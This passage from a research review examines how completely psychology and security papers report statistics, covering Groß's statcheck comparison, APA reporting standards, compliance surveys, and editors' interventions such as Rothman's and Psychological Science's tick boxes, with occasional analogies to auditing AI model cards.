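This makes the zero meaningless, but a gap remains. If all 33 missing articles were incomplete, the journal's share would be 25%, against 61% in security, and Cramér's V would fall to about 0.36. If Groß's count for security is right, the true difference should lie between that and his figure.

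That count may be somewhat too high, because statcheck reads only APA format, which security authors had no reason to use. An author who wrote "t = 2.52, df = 24, p = .019" supplied everything needed for the check, but the program would have picked up only the p-value. Groß transcribed eight papers that statcheck could not read at all and checked its output by hand, but some complete results may still have been counted as incomplete.

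Format is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though. *Misuse, Misreporting, Misinterpretation of Statistical Methods in Usable Privacy and Security Papers* (Tang, Bauer and Christin, 2025) examined 121 papers with significance tests from ten SOUPS conferences over 20 years. Of these, 58% lacked information needed to verify an assertion, such as exactly which test was run. Groß used a different measure and the periods overlap, so the similar percentages don't show that reporting hasn't changed since 2016. But they suggest that the missing information was a real problem.

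An audit of AI model cards could easily overstate compliance. If the auditors collected only cards that report a standard error, they would find perfect compliance. They need to start with every card that reports a score and read the ones that don't follow the expected format.

### The same error rates where results were complete

Groß also compared the papers that remained after he left out the incomplete ones, and found that those in the journal did not contain fewer errors than those in security research. The table gives the counts from his tables and from the editorial.

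| Outcome | All security papers (114) | Security papers with a complete result (45) | Journal articles with a complete result (98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 (24%) | 27 (60%) | 57 (58%) |
| Inconsistency only | 12 (11%) | 12 (27%) | 25 (26%) |
| Decision error | 6 (5%) | 6 (13%) | 16 (16%) |
| Incomplete | 69 (61%) | – | – |

Cramér's V for this comparison was 0.037, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.139 and a p-value of .906. This comparison is fairer than the main one because it limits both fields to papers with at least one complete result.

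Individual test results were inconsistent at about the same rate in security research and in the journal. In security, statcheck flagged 34 of 252 complete results. Groß checked these by hand and found 5 false alarms, three of which involved p-values that had been properly corrected for multiple tests. The remaining 29 errors make up 12% of the complete results. In the journal, Elson and Przybylski counted 129 inconsistencies among 1,036 results, also 12%. Decision errors were more common in security, at 4% of complete results compared with 2% in the journal, but one 2007 paper contained five of the ten decision errors in security.

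With only 45 security papers, this is weak evidence that the two fields are equally accurate. The comparison might well miss a difference of 15 percentage points, in either direction, in the share of papers with an error. Complete reporting was also voluntary, so the researchers who reported complete results in these 45 papers may be the more careful ones in the field, and the other 69 papers may contain more errors. Groß assumes that the error rate in those 69 is at least as high.

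Still, this comparison gives no evidence that requiring authors to print their numbers makes those numbers more accurate. The errors in both fields also tended to favour the authors. In the journal, 19 of the 23 decision errors made a result look significant when the recalculated p-value was above .05. In security, the printed p-value was smaller than the recalculated one in 22 of the 34 flagged results.

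Because the journal's results were complete, outsiders could find the errors. Elson and Przybylski needed only the published articles and statcheck, a free program, and they announced in the same editorial that the journal would run it on all forthcoming papers before publication. Nobody can check the 1,523 incomplete security tests this way without contacting the researchers who reported them.

### Did the standard cause the difference?

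Groß credits the mandate for the journal's complete reporting, but his data can't separate the mandate's effect from other differences between the two fields. He compared security research with a single journal at one point in time. The Journal of Media Psychology covers how people select, use and experience media, so its authors and reviewers mostly have a background in psychology or communication research. Many of them probably learned APA format as students and would use it whatever the journal's rule, as linguists seem to do.

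Groß also doesn't describe how the journal enforces the standard. Hogrefe, not the APA, publishes the journal, so the APA's editorial policies don't automatically apply to it.

The editorial contains some evidence that authors reported complete test results more from habit than because of the APA's rules. JARS also covers intended sample sizes, but when Elson and Przybylski searched the journal's articles for the word "power", the usual term in sample size calculations, they found only one article that reported a sample size determined in advance. If the rules were the main reason for the complete test results, authors should have followed this rule more often too. The comparison isn't perfect, since JARS dates only from 2008 and the format for test results is much older.

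Another possible explanation is that most of the security papers appeared at conferences, where reviewers have less time to send a manuscript back for missing numbers. Five of the seven papers from the two security journals in the sample were also incomplete. Seven papers are too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that journal publication alone solves the problem.

Groß's comparison is compatible with either a large or a small effect of the APA standard. A better test would follow the same journals before and after their rules change, as other researchers have done.

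### A workshop that recommended APA style

In 2019 Groß co-chaired the programme committee of a one-day workshop on Socio-Technical Aspects in Security (STAST), which gave him a chance to try a softer version of his proposal. The call for papers (STAST, 2019) encouraged authors to follow APA guidelines in reporting test statistics, effect sizes and confidence intervals. The organisers also said they would run statcheck on the submissions and show the reports to reviewers.

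Of 28 submitted papers, nine contained statistical tests. Six of these gave exact p-values, four gave effect sizes and three reported their statistics in APA format. Under the same lenient rule as before, five of the nine were incomplete, almost the same share as in the main sample.

The submission guidelines recommended that authors "consider" APA conventions and "ideally" include appropriate effect sizes with their statistics (STAST, 2019), so the five papers without effect sizes broke no rule. Groß writes that the guidelines required effect sizes, which would make four out of nine a poor compliance rate. Nine papers is a very small sample, and these were first submissions, before any reviewer had asked for changes. But the result fits the previous decade, when published advice did not make security papers more complete either.

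The workshop also showed that statcheck reveals little about whether an analysis is right. Three of the nine papers had serious problems. One contained invalid statistics, and two used the wrong method for their experiment, such as a test for separate groups when the same people had taken part in both conditions. Statcheck flagged two of these three papers, but the committee members found the actual errors. To do so, they had to compare the analysis with the design of the study, which no program could do from the three numbers in a reported result. Tang and colleagues found a related mistake in 23% of their SOUPS papers, which used tests that did not properly account for measurements that depended on each other.

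Groß recommended that the field write its own reporting standard or adopt an existing one, perhaps only the parts of APA style that make results checkable. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) described the field as "still developing standards for its research" in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*. They searched 13 venues for papers that repeated an earlier user study and found 24 published over ten years, none of them an exact replication. So probably nobody has repeated the studies behind most of the results that Groß could not check from the papers alone.

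## Effect sizes and confidence intervals that stayed unreported

Psychologists seem to report test statistics and degrees of freedom largely out of habit. Effect sizes and confidence intervals are a better test of what a written rule can achieve, because few psychologists reported them when the APA began asking for them in the 1990s.

### From encouragement to a minimum expectation

The APA has given statistical advice in its manual since the first edition of 1952. In the fourth edition, from 1994, it "encouraged" authors to report effect sizes but attached no consequence to leaving them out. *A Reassessment of ANOVA Reporting Practices* (Zhou and Skidmore, 2017) cites two reviews that found almost no effect sizes in articles from 1994 and 1995, though researchers had barely had time to react to the new edition.

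As critics attacked psychology's reliance on significance tests, the APA appointed a Task Force on Statistical Inference, which reported in 1999. *Reporting Practices and Use of Quantitative Methods in Canadian Journal Articles* (Counsell and Harlow, 2016) summarises its recommendations: authors should always present effect sizes and should give a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, for each one. But the task force could only advise. In its 2001 manual, the APA called effect sizes "almost always necessary" and "strongly recommended" confidence intervals. The manual also listed missing effect sizes among the defects that editors find in manuscripts, which implied that an editor might object, but the APA did not tell editors to do so.

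The 2010 edition has the firmest wording, in its sentence about "minimum expectations for all APA journals". Cumming and colleagues (2012), in *The statistical recommendations of the American Psychological Association Publication Manual*, call its changes to the statistical advice the most far-reaching since 1952. Geoff Cumming had served on the group that revised this part of the manual. Authors now had to report effect sizes for everything they studied, significant or not, and to base their interpretation on estimates and intervals wherever possible. But Counsell and Harlow quote another sentence from the same edition, which says only that including intervals "can be an extremely effective way of reporting results". An author could read the rule as a requirement or as advice, and the APA did not say what would happen to a manuscript that fell short.

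In the 2018 revision of JARS, Appelbaum and colleagues asked for an effect size and an interval for each test "when possible", and the APA kept those words in its 2020 checklist. Their item on abstracts is weaker because it lets authors give effect sizes and confidence intervals "or statistical significance levels", so the part of an article that most people read can still omit the size of the effect. Appelbaum and colleagues expected compliance to become "routine and minimally burdensome" and set no penalty for omissions. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* (2025) describes the standards as "non-binding", though several of the APA journals it examined had written them into their submission guidelines.

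### What the surveys found

Several teams have counted how often authors followed this advice. Cumming and colleagues report an earlier survey, led by Cumming, of ten leading journals. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards* reports a count of articles from 2011 and the main results of a much larger review by Fritz, Scherndl and Kühberger. The most recent figures come from *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, for which Böschen (2023) used software to read almost 58,000 articles.

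| Journals | Years | Sample | Unit counted | With an effect size | With a confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide selection of psychology journals | 1990–2007 | More than 6,000 articles | Article | 38% | About 10% |
| Ten leading psychology journals | 1998, then 2005–2006 | Samples of articles | Article | – | 4%, then 11% |
| Journal of Experimental Psychology: General | 2009–2010 | Articles from both years | Analysis | Fewer than half | None on an effect size |
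| Neuropsychology | 2011 | 75 articles | Article | 61% | 9% |
| Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied | 2011 | 30 articles | Article | 90% | Under 10% or 23% |
| Three APA journals | 2012 | 261 tests from 82 articles | Test | 46% | None |
| Four Canadian journals | 2013 | 153 analyses from 65 articles | Analysis | 86% of those with a significance test | 10% |
| Twelve psychology and general journals | 2010–2015, then 2016–2021 | 57,909 articles | Article, read by software | Cohen's d in 15%, then 24%, of articles with t tests | 21%, then 32% |

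(*High Impact = High Statistical Standards* gives two incompatible figures for intervals in the Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied, so the table has both.)

People who read psychology journal articles and counted both effect sizes and confidence intervals found effect sizes far more often. Both have become more common over time. The 38% figure for effect sizes is an average over 18 years, and *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* notes that the share had reached 67% by 2007 outside clinical psychology. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, still cite 38% for effect sizes and 10% for confidence intervals as the rates for published psychology articles, although the newest articles behind those figures are almost twenty years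 old.

Böschen found that confidence intervals became more common in all twelve of his journals. Four of the twelve belong to the APA. In 2021, eleven years after the APA had called intervals a minimum expectation for all its journals, software found them in 13% of articles in Behavioral Neuroscience, 41% in the Journal of Family Psychology, 44% in Psychology and Aging and 65% in the Journal of Abnormal Psychology. The highest rate among the twelve, 90%, was in the Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin, which the APA does not publish and which seems to have changed its own rules in 2015.

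Authors often report effect sizes and confidence intervals without discussing them. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards* counted any comment on an interval as an interpretation. By that standard, 14% of the articles in Neuropsychology that reported an interval interpreted it. Authors discussed effect sizes more often, but still in fewer than half of the articles that reported one.

However, Böschen also found that among articles with p-values, the share with at least one complete test result, the kind that statcheck can verify, fell from 67% before 2016 to 55% afterwards. His software reads only running text, so authors may have moved more of their results into tables. The mix of journals also changed, as two open-access journals, PLOS ONE and Frontiers in Psychology, supplied a growing share of the articles. Still, auditors need to track each required item separately, because authors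 can begin to supply one statistic while supplying another less often.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Surveys that count articles find higher reporting rates than surveys that count tests, because a single effect size is enough for an article to count. Suppose authors attach an effect size to one test in five, at random, and every article contains ten tests. The reporting rate would be 20% if counted by test but 89% if counted by article, since only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the articles would have no effect size. The 90% for the Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied and the 46% for the three APA journals could therefore reflect much the same behaviour. An audit of model cards would have the same problem. If a developer gave a standard error for one benchmark out of thirty, its compliance rate would be 100% if the auditor counted cards and 3% if the auditor counted results.

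The surveys also use different definitions of effect size. Cumming and colleagues define it as the amount of anything of interest, so even a group's average counts. Counsell and Harlow used a similar definition, which largely explains their figure of 86%. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards* counted a number only if the article called it an effect size. Zhou and Skidmore recorded standardised measures such as Cohen's d. Under the broadest definition, the reporting rule requires very little, and almost every quantitative article complies with it.

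Confidence intervals raise a similar problem, because the intervals around two groups' averages can overlap even when the interval around the difference between them excludes zero. In the invented experiment on 64 students, the 95% interval would run from 20.6 to 23.4 marks for those who reread the text and from 23.1 to 25.9 for those who quizzed themselves. The interval for the difference would run from 0.5 to 4.5 marks. A reader given only the two group intervals might see the overlap and wrongly conclude that there is no clear difference. Böschen and *High Impact = High Statistical Standards* both counted intervals of any kind, while the zero for the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General refers only to intervals around effect sizes.

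Software and human readers miss different things. Böschen's program could process far more articles than people could, but it ignored tables and figures, so his rates are probably too low. Human coders can read tables, but they sometimes disagree. In *High Impact = High Statistical Standards*, two coders agreed in 90% of cases on whether the authors had interpreted an effect size or interval, and almost always on simpler questions. For consistency, Zhou and Skidmore coded at most five tests per article, all from its first study.

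Because of these differences, the figures of 4% in 1998 and 32% after 2015 can't be read as a single trend. The safest comparisons are within one survey, between years or journals that the researchers treated the same way.

### What a missing number costs the reader

A missing effect size does little harm if the reader can calculate it. For two separate groups, Cohen's d equals t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With t = 2.50 and 32 students in each group, d is 0.63. Most of the tests that Zhou and Skidmore examined compared two groups, so readers could have calculated d themselves.

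Readers could have worked out a missing effect size from the t value and the group sizes, or from the groups' averages and standard deviations. JARS asks for group sizes and standard deviations, but authors left out the group sizes for 210 of the 261 tests and gave each group's standard deviation for only 31% of the tests. From "t(62) = 2.50" a reader can tell that 64 students took part but not how they were divided. If 54 had reread the text and 10 had quizzed themselves, d would be 0.86.

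Missing details kept two of the survey teams from making checks they had wanted to make. Counsell and Harlow had planned to judge whether each article's analysis was appropriate, but dropped the idea because too few articles gave enough detail. Zhou and Skidmore wanted to check whether the data met the assumptions of the tests, for example that scores vary about equally in each group, but couldn't because most authors did not report enough of the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. For 94% of the tests, authors did not mention assumptions at all.

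Some of these omissions may be legitimate, because JARS asks authors to report problems with statistical assumptions, and an author who checked and found none can comply by writing nothing. Readers can't tell this author from one who never checked. Appelbaum and colleagues avoided the same ambiguity in their item on side effects in experiments, which ends with the instruction "If none, state so." The same instruction would be useful in a standard for AI evaluations, for instance after an item on questions that the developer excluded from a benchmark.

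In clinical research, the omissions matter to practitioners. Cumming and colleagues describe a study of 193 trials of psychological therapies, 99% of which used significance tests while few gave confidence intervals. Clinical psychologists told the same researchers that they wanted to learn from such a trial how large and how clinically important the benefit was, as well as whether the therapy worked, but a p-value is evidence only about whether it worked.

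### Newer items: samples and questionnaires

The APA keeps adding reporting standards, and compliance with the newer ones is just as uneven. Its *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Race, Ethnicity, and Culture*, published in 2023, are recommendations on how to write about these subjects in psychology articles. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) compared them with all 1,217 articles of research on people published in six leading journals in 2024.

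Almost all authors justified their choice of sample, as the standards recommend. Far fewer analysed diversity within it, and practice varied widely between journals. Authors can justify a sample in one sentence after the study is over, but to analyse it by ethnic group they must have asked participants about their ethnicity and recruited enough people from each group. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that an item is easy to satisfy.

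Martingano and colleagues also found that authors describe their participants much more fully than in 2014, but still often leave out race, ethnicity, education and socioeconomic status. This may be partly because some psychologists doubt that such details matter in every study. In *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, Sherman (2024) defends using convenience samples, meaning whoever is easy to recruit, in basic research. An author who agrees might consider a table of ethnic backgrounds irrelevant.

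A study of 919 brain-imaging articles from 2019 found that only 31.2% gave reasons for missing images, 14.8% reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 19.4% identified the population they wanted to draw conclusions about. The study, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, did not set out to measure compliance with JARS, but JARS has items on all three.

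Questionnaires are another weak spot. *Measurement Reporting Practices in Social and Personality Psychology Articles* (2026) examines 1,198 questionnaire measures from 425 articles in Social Psychological and Personality Science, published between 2010 and 2020. The abstract in the Association for Psychological Science's *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* gives the rates item by item:

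| Information about the questionnaire | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Name | 31% |
| Citation | 53% |
| Example question | 66% |
| Number of questions | 76% |

The first two rates look worse than they are, because researchers often write a few questions for a single study, and such a questionnaire has no name and no earlier publication to cite. But every questionnaire has a number of questions, and researchers left that number out for about a quarter of the measures, although they certainly knew it and could have reported it in one word. Readers also need this number for the GRIM test, since the possible averages depend on how many answers went into them.

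*Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (2026), which compares original studies with replications, reports a similar finding. Information on whether a questionnaire gives consistent scores and whether it measures what the authors say it does was "the exception rather than the rule". The paper recommends giving measurement standards more prominence, but notes that earlier attempts to make other parts of articles more transparent have had limited success.

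### Why authors leave the numbers out

Counsell and Harlow suggest that the APA's recommendations may not be strong enough. The wording is soft in places, but firmer wording has not always worked better. In its 2010 manual, the APA told authors to "always include" a measure of variability, such as the standard error, with an estimate. Authors in the Canadian journals gave a standard error for only 26% of analyses, though some may have given a standard deviation instead. Zhou and Skidmore also cite an older review of journals that explicitly required effect sizes. Authors in those journals reported them for 47% of t tests and 69% of analyses of variance (ANOVAs), which compare the averages of two or more groups.

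Reporting can be common even when the wording is soft. Medical editors' shared guidelines also asked for confidence intervals or similar measures only "when possible", yet *High Impact = High Statistical Standards* reports that in 2011 intervals appeared in 84% of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and 93% in The Lancet. Medicine does have a firmer rule for clinical trials, the CONSORT checklist, but the gap between 93% in The Lancet and 9% in Neuropsychology still seems much too large for a difference in phrasing to explain.

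Habit probably explains part of the underreporting. Cumming and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to think in terms of estimates after a lifetime of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. All 261 tests in Zhou and Skidmore's sample came with a p-value, but only 95 of the 292 p-values were exact, and most of the others followed the old convention of giving a threshold such as "p < .01". But habits can change fairly quickly, and psychologists were apparently willing to show uncertainty on a graph. In Cumming's survey of ten journals, the share of articles with error bars in a figure rose from 11% to 38% in about eight years, while the share with confidence intervals only reached 11%.

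The influence of software is easier to demonstrate. After an ANOVA, authors can report η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores associated with group membership. A related measure, partial η², first removes the variation due to other factors in the experiment. When an experiment has only one factor, the two numbers are identical and η² is the proper name. About 81% of Zhou and Skidmore's tests had one factor, yet authors reported partial η² more often than any other effect size. SPSS, a widely used statistics program, prints the label "partial η²" however many factors there are, and many authors presumably copied it from the output.

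Counsell and Harlow explain omissions the same way, arguing that few researchers will calculate a confidence interval for Cohen's d if their program does not print one. Neither pair tested this directly by comparing researchers who used different programs, and 80% of the articles that Zhou and Skidmore read did not mention the software. But of all the proposed causes, this would be the easiest to fix. If benchmarking programs printed a standard error next to every score, developers would have to deliberately leave it out.

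Many researchers may also be unsure what to report or how to calculate it. Most graduate students in North America take only about a year of statistics, according to Counsell and Harlow. Students at the University of Vienna must follow the APA manual, but the 250 economic psychology theses from there included a standardised effect size for only 36% of their main tests. In a separate survey, 69% of psychology students said they referred to effect sizes in their theses, though some may have overstated what they did or had something other than a standardised measure in mind.

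Augusteijn and colleagues concluded from 300 theses at Tilburg University that students report their results in more detail than published researchers do. If so, inexperience can't be the main problem. But the theses date from 2017 to 2020, and the published rates they cite, 38% for effect sizes and 10% for intervals, are old averages, so the students may only have been ahead of the researchers of twenty years earlier.

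Lack of space, which Counsell and Harlow also mention, is a weak excuse. An effect size and its interval take up less than a line, and JARS lets authors put details in online supplements. The Vienna students left out most effect sizes even though they had no formal length limit.

Researchers may also omit intervals because the intervals make their studies look bad. Augusteijn and colleagues cite a median sample of 62 people in published psychology articles and use d = 0.35 as an example of a typical effect. In a study of that size with two equal groups, the 95% interval around that effect would run from about −0.15 to 0.85, or from a slightly harmful effect to a large beneficial one. An author claiming a benefit has little reason to report that interval. None of the surveys tested whether researchers are more likely to omit intervals when their estimates are imprecise, so this explanation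 remains a guess. AI developers would have the same motive when two models' scores are close and the newer one is slightly ahead.

Finally, authors may leave these numbers out because nobody asks for them. Counsell and Harlow argue that researchers report what journals require and use the remaining space for what they find important. Readers and examiners don't seem to reward completeness either. Supervisors at Tilburg didn't give higher grades to theses with fuller reporting, and the brain-imaging articles that reported more of the expected details weren't cited more often in their first two years.

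The differences between journals support this explanation best. Psychologists in neighbouring fields have similar training, use much the same software and have access to the same APA manual, yet in 2021 the share of articles with a confidence interval ranged from 13% to 90% across Böschen's journals. Some of this variation reflects their subjects, since Behavioral Neuroscience and the Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin publish very different kinds of research. But the Bulletin's share rose from 55% in 2014 to 87% in 2015, which is too fast to be explained by changes in researchers' training or subjects.

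## Journals and editors that tightened their instructions

The change at the Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin suggests that a journal can, within a year, change what its authors report. Researchers have measured the results in five cases where editors tried to do this. Some editors only gave advice, while others made it hard to publish without following it.

| Journal | What editors wanted | How firmly they asked | Who could enforce it | Articles studied |
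|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory & Cognition, 1994–1997 | Error bars in figures, fewer significance tests | Strong encouragement | The editor | 696 from before, during and after, plus 309 in other journals |
| American Journal of Public Health, mid-1980s | Confidence intervals instead of p-values | An instruction in letters asking for revisions | The assistant editor | 594 from 1982–2000 |
| Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology, from 1997 | Effect sizes, later also confidence intervals | Encouragement, then a requirement from 2005 | The editors | 239 up to 2001, then treatment studies up to 2008 |
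| Psychonomic Society journals, from November 2012 | Power analyses, effect sizes, confidence intervals | Guidelines | Each journal's editors | 1,272 from 2013 and 2015, including one outside journal |
| Psychological Science, from January 2014 | Effect sizes, confidence intervals, details of samples and exclusions | Recommendations, tick boxes and badges | Authors ticked the boxes, editors awarded the badges | 1,077 from 2013–2015, including one outside journal |

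Error bars are the lines on a graph that mark the uncertainty around each average. A power analysis, ideally done before a study begins, calculates how many participants the study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

### Advice from an editor and from a society

Geoffrey Loftus, a psychologist at the University of Washington, thought significance tests were holding his field back. While editor of Memory & Cognition, he complained in the Science News article *Null Science* that they gave researchers "only the illusion of insight". He urged authors to avoid the tests and plot averages with error bars. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Change in Editorship*, authors had to send him manuscripts starting in January 1993, a year before his term began, so he could apply the policy from his first issues.

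Under Loftus, the share of articles with error bars in a figure rose to 47%. This was unusually high for psychology, since Cumming's survey of ten leading journals found error bars in only 11% of articles in 1998. But authors rarely used the bars to interpret their results, and almost all still ran significance tests. In an email survey, some authors supported the policy, but others remained attached to traditional methods.

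Error bars became less common again after Loftus left, and the habit of using them had barely spread to other journals. The researchers who assessed his policy also read 309 articles published elsewhere, comparing authors who had published in *Memory & Cognition* under Loftus with authors who had not. *A snapshot look at replication and statistical reporting practices in psychology journals* (Imam and Frate, 2019) reports that 95% of these articles contained significance tests and only 5% contained confidence intervals.

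The average article in *Memory & Cognition* had grown from 6.2 pages in 1973 to 12 in 1996, and the next editor, Morton Ann Gernsbacher, asked authors to write less in *Editorial* (Gernsbacher, 1998). The editorial doesn't mention error bars or significance tests. Loftus's policy had only been one editor's advice, so Gernsbacher did not need to repeal it. In 2015, 30% of the journal's articles still gave no standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval in their results.

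By then the Psychonomic Society, which owns the journal, had tried a policy that did not depend on one person. In 2012 its publications committee, its ethics committee and the editors of its six journals jointly issued statistical guidelines. The guidelines strongly encouraged power analyses and asked authors to report effect sizes with confidence intervals as well as significance tests. Two researchers then read every empirical article that five of the journals published in 2013 and 2015. Most of the 2013 articles appeared too early for the guidelines to have had much influence. The researchers also read every empirical article from those two years in The Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology, which publishes similar research but belongs to a society that had issued no such guidelines.

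The share of articles with an effect size rose from 61% to 70% in the society's journals and from 58% to 71% in the outside journal. Reporting rose more in the outside journal, so there is no sign that the guidelines sped up the increase.

The share of articles with a power analysis rose from 5% to 11% in the society's journals, where the guidelines applied, and stayed at about 2% in the outside one. The guidelines probably caused this increase, but almost nine in ten of the society's articles still had no power analysis. Compliance was even worse for confidence intervals around effect sizes, which the guidelines specifically recommended. Only two of the society's articles from 2015 contained one.

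The outside journal was also ahead on the basic step of reporting variability. In 2015, 95% of its articles gave some measure of it, compared with 81% in the society's journals, so these guidelines do not explain why authors report a standard deviation.

### Instructions that were hard to refuse

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, set a much blunter policy as assistant editor of the American Journal of Public Health in the mid-1980s, and he put it in the letters that asked authors to revise and resubmit. Fidler (2006), in *Should psychology abandon p values and teach CIs instead?*, quotes one of these letters: "All references to statistical hypothesis testing and statistical significance should be removed". An author who received this was close to publication and knew that Rothman would read the next version.

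In 1982, two years before Rothman started, 63% of the journal's articles relied on p-values alone. By 1986 only 6% did, and the share with a confidence interval had risen from 10% to 54%. (An earlier paper by the same team puts the 6% at 5%.)

The use of p-values fell more than the use of intervals rose. If articles that "relied on p-values alone" were those with p-values and no intervals, then articles with neither rose from 27% to 40% of the total. Some authors may have deleted their p-values without replacing them. The journal may also have published more articles that needed no inferential statistics.

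Rothman was even stricter at his next journal, Epidemiology, where he told authors that "we do not publish [significance tests] at all". In 2000, more than 90% of its articles contained confidence intervals and none contained a p-value.

There is no comparison journal for these figures, and epidemiologists were already changing their habits. Confidence intervals were almost absent from epidemiological articles in 1970 and very common by 1990, so Rothman was not responsible for the whole increase. But a general trend is very unlikely to have cut sole reliance on p-values from 63% to 6% in four years, and it did not produce a journal with no p-values.

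His policy also had a better chance of outlasting him than Loftus's did, because several other medical journals introduced similar rules in the 1980s. Authors who had learned to calculate confidence intervals for one journal needed them for others too. The committee that writes medical editors' shared guidelines also endorsed confidence intervals, and by 2003 about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals contained them.

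The Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology, which tried both encouragement and requirements, may be a more informative case than those from medicine, because medicine and psychology have different methods and traditions. Its editor Philip Kendall began encouraging authors in 1997 to look beyond statistical significance. Researchers who examined 239 of its articles found that the share reporting confidence intervals had reached only 17% by 2001. In 2005 the journal began requiring effect sizes and confidence intervals for a study's main outcomes.

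Odgaard and Fowler (2010) compared treatment studies from before and after the change to see how authors responded. By 2008, 94% of the studies gave an effect size, but only 40% gave a confidence interval for one. The 40% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, which counted intervals of any kind in all types of research. Intervals around effect sizes are much rarer, and the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General published none in 2009 and 2010. The 40% was very high by that standard, but the editors still published most of these studies without the intervals they had officially required.

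One reason may be that many authors did not know how to calculate the interval. Odgaard and Fowler supplied formulas, but one was wrong. Eight years after the requirement took effect, Lerner and Mikami (2013) gave two accurate alternatives in *Correct Effect Size Estimates for Strength of Association Statistics* and asked authors to specify which formula they had used.

Medical researchers had help with confidence intervals much sooner. In 1989, Martin Gardner and Douglas Altman published a textbook on them that came with software, because most statistics textbooks did not explain the necessary methods. In *Lessons learned from statistical reform efforts in other disciplines*, Fidler and Cumming (2007) count such practical guidance and the importance of editors among the main lessons for reformers.

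### Recommendations, tick boxes and badges

Until the end of 2013, Psychological Science referred authors to the APA's rules. Then its editor, Eric Eich, introduced instructions specific to the journal. The journal recommended reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, and using meta-analysis to combine the results of several studies within one article. It required authors to tick boxes confirming that they had reported certain details, including which data they had excluded and how they had chosen their sample size. Authors could earn a badge on the published article by posting their data or materials publicly, or by registering their plans in advance.

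*The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) compared Psychological Science with the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General, which kept the same editor and continued to refer authors to the APA manual throughout. Psychological Science had accepted all of its 2013 articles under the old rules and most of its 2015 articles under the new ones.

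| What the article contained | How Psychological Science asked for it | Psychological Science, 2013 → 2015 | Journal of Experimental Psychology: General, 2013 → 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence interval | Recommendation | 28% → 70% | 26% → 52% |
| A meta-analysis of its own studies, where possible | Recommendation | 4% → 3% | 0% → 10% |
| The criteria for excluding data | Tick box | 12% → 65% | 32% → 46% |
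| How the authors chose the sample size | Tick box | 5% → 43% | 7% → 48% |
| Data, or a statement of how to get them | Badge | 3% → 39% | 1% → 2% |

The first row is the best-known result, and people usually remember it as a rise from 28% to 70%. But the other journal gained 26 percentage points without changing its rules, so only about 16 of the 42 points at Psychological Science can plausibly be attributed to its new rules. That estimate is rough because there was only one journal on each side.

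There is more evidence that intervals were spreading anyway. Imam and Frate looked at 1,157 articles from 2011 and 2015 in Psychological Science and three other journals, two of which specialise in research on behaviour, and found that intervals became more common in all four. Some of this increase could be an indirect effect of the new rules, as Giofrè and colleagues mention, since psychologists read and write for more than one journal. If so, comparing the journals understates the effect of Eich's rules.

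The two tick-box items had very different results. Reporting of exclusions rose by 53 percentage points at Psychological Science, against 14 at the comparison journal. Explanations of sample size rose by 38 points, against 41 at the comparison journal, so the box had no clear extra effect on them. When Giofrè and colleagues counted only articles with a power analysis done in advance, the share rose from 1% to 20% at Psychological Science and from 2% to 33% at the comparison journal. Psychologists in general had become worried about small samples, and reviewers at both journals were probably asking about them.

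Badges were associated with the clearest difference between the journals. The table also counts articles whose authors only promised to send the data on request, but when only posted data are counted, the 2015 share was still 34% with badges and 2% without.

Giofrè and colleagues suspect that many authors do the bare minimum, and that journals therefore get more compliance by spelling out their requirements than by referring authors to the APA manual, even when the content is nearly the same. This explanation fits the results for exclusions and open data, but not those for sample size or meta-analysis. The new instructions also differed from the old ones in more than where they appeared. Authors can forget to check a long manual, but they have to make a false statement to get around a box they must tick.

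Eich's successor, Stephen Lindsay, took over in July 2015 and kept the rules. A 2022 follow-up by Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues, also titled *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors’ reporting of statistics*, covered another 1,319 articles from the same two journals. In 2020, 76% of articles in Psychological Science had a confidence interval, compared with 55% in the other journal. Reporting did not fall back as it had after Loftus left. By then, the comparison journal had nearly caught up on reporting exclusions, at 79% compared with 83% in Psychological Science. For exclusions, the tick box seems to have brought the change forward by a few years.

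### Why some of the interventions worked better

Rothman's intervention was the strongest. He gave authors a clear instruction and could hold up a paper until they complied. Loftus had the same power but mainly encouraged authors, and his influence faded when he left. The Psychonomic Society's guidelines did not depend on any one editor, but most authors ignored them and still published. The Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology formally required confidence intervals, but its editors let many authors publish without them.

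Checking each paper before acceptance therefore seems to matter more than calling a rule a requirement. The steep fall in errors at the two journals that ran statcheck during peer review supports this. It also matters whether the rules last. Fidler wrote in 2006 that editorial policies in psychology had achieved only limited and short-lived change. Psychological Science has since been an exception, because its rules were part of the submission process and so survived a change of editor.

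Five cases can't prove much about any single factor, because they span three decades and the editors asked for different things. Authors can report a confidence interval in a line of text, but they have to do a power analysis before the study, so a journal that asks for both should expect different compliance rates even if it enforces them equally. The case for a named checker also rests heavily on Rothman, whose field was already moving toward the practices he favored. No journal has randomly assigned papers to strict or lenient versions of its statistical rules, which would settle the matter.

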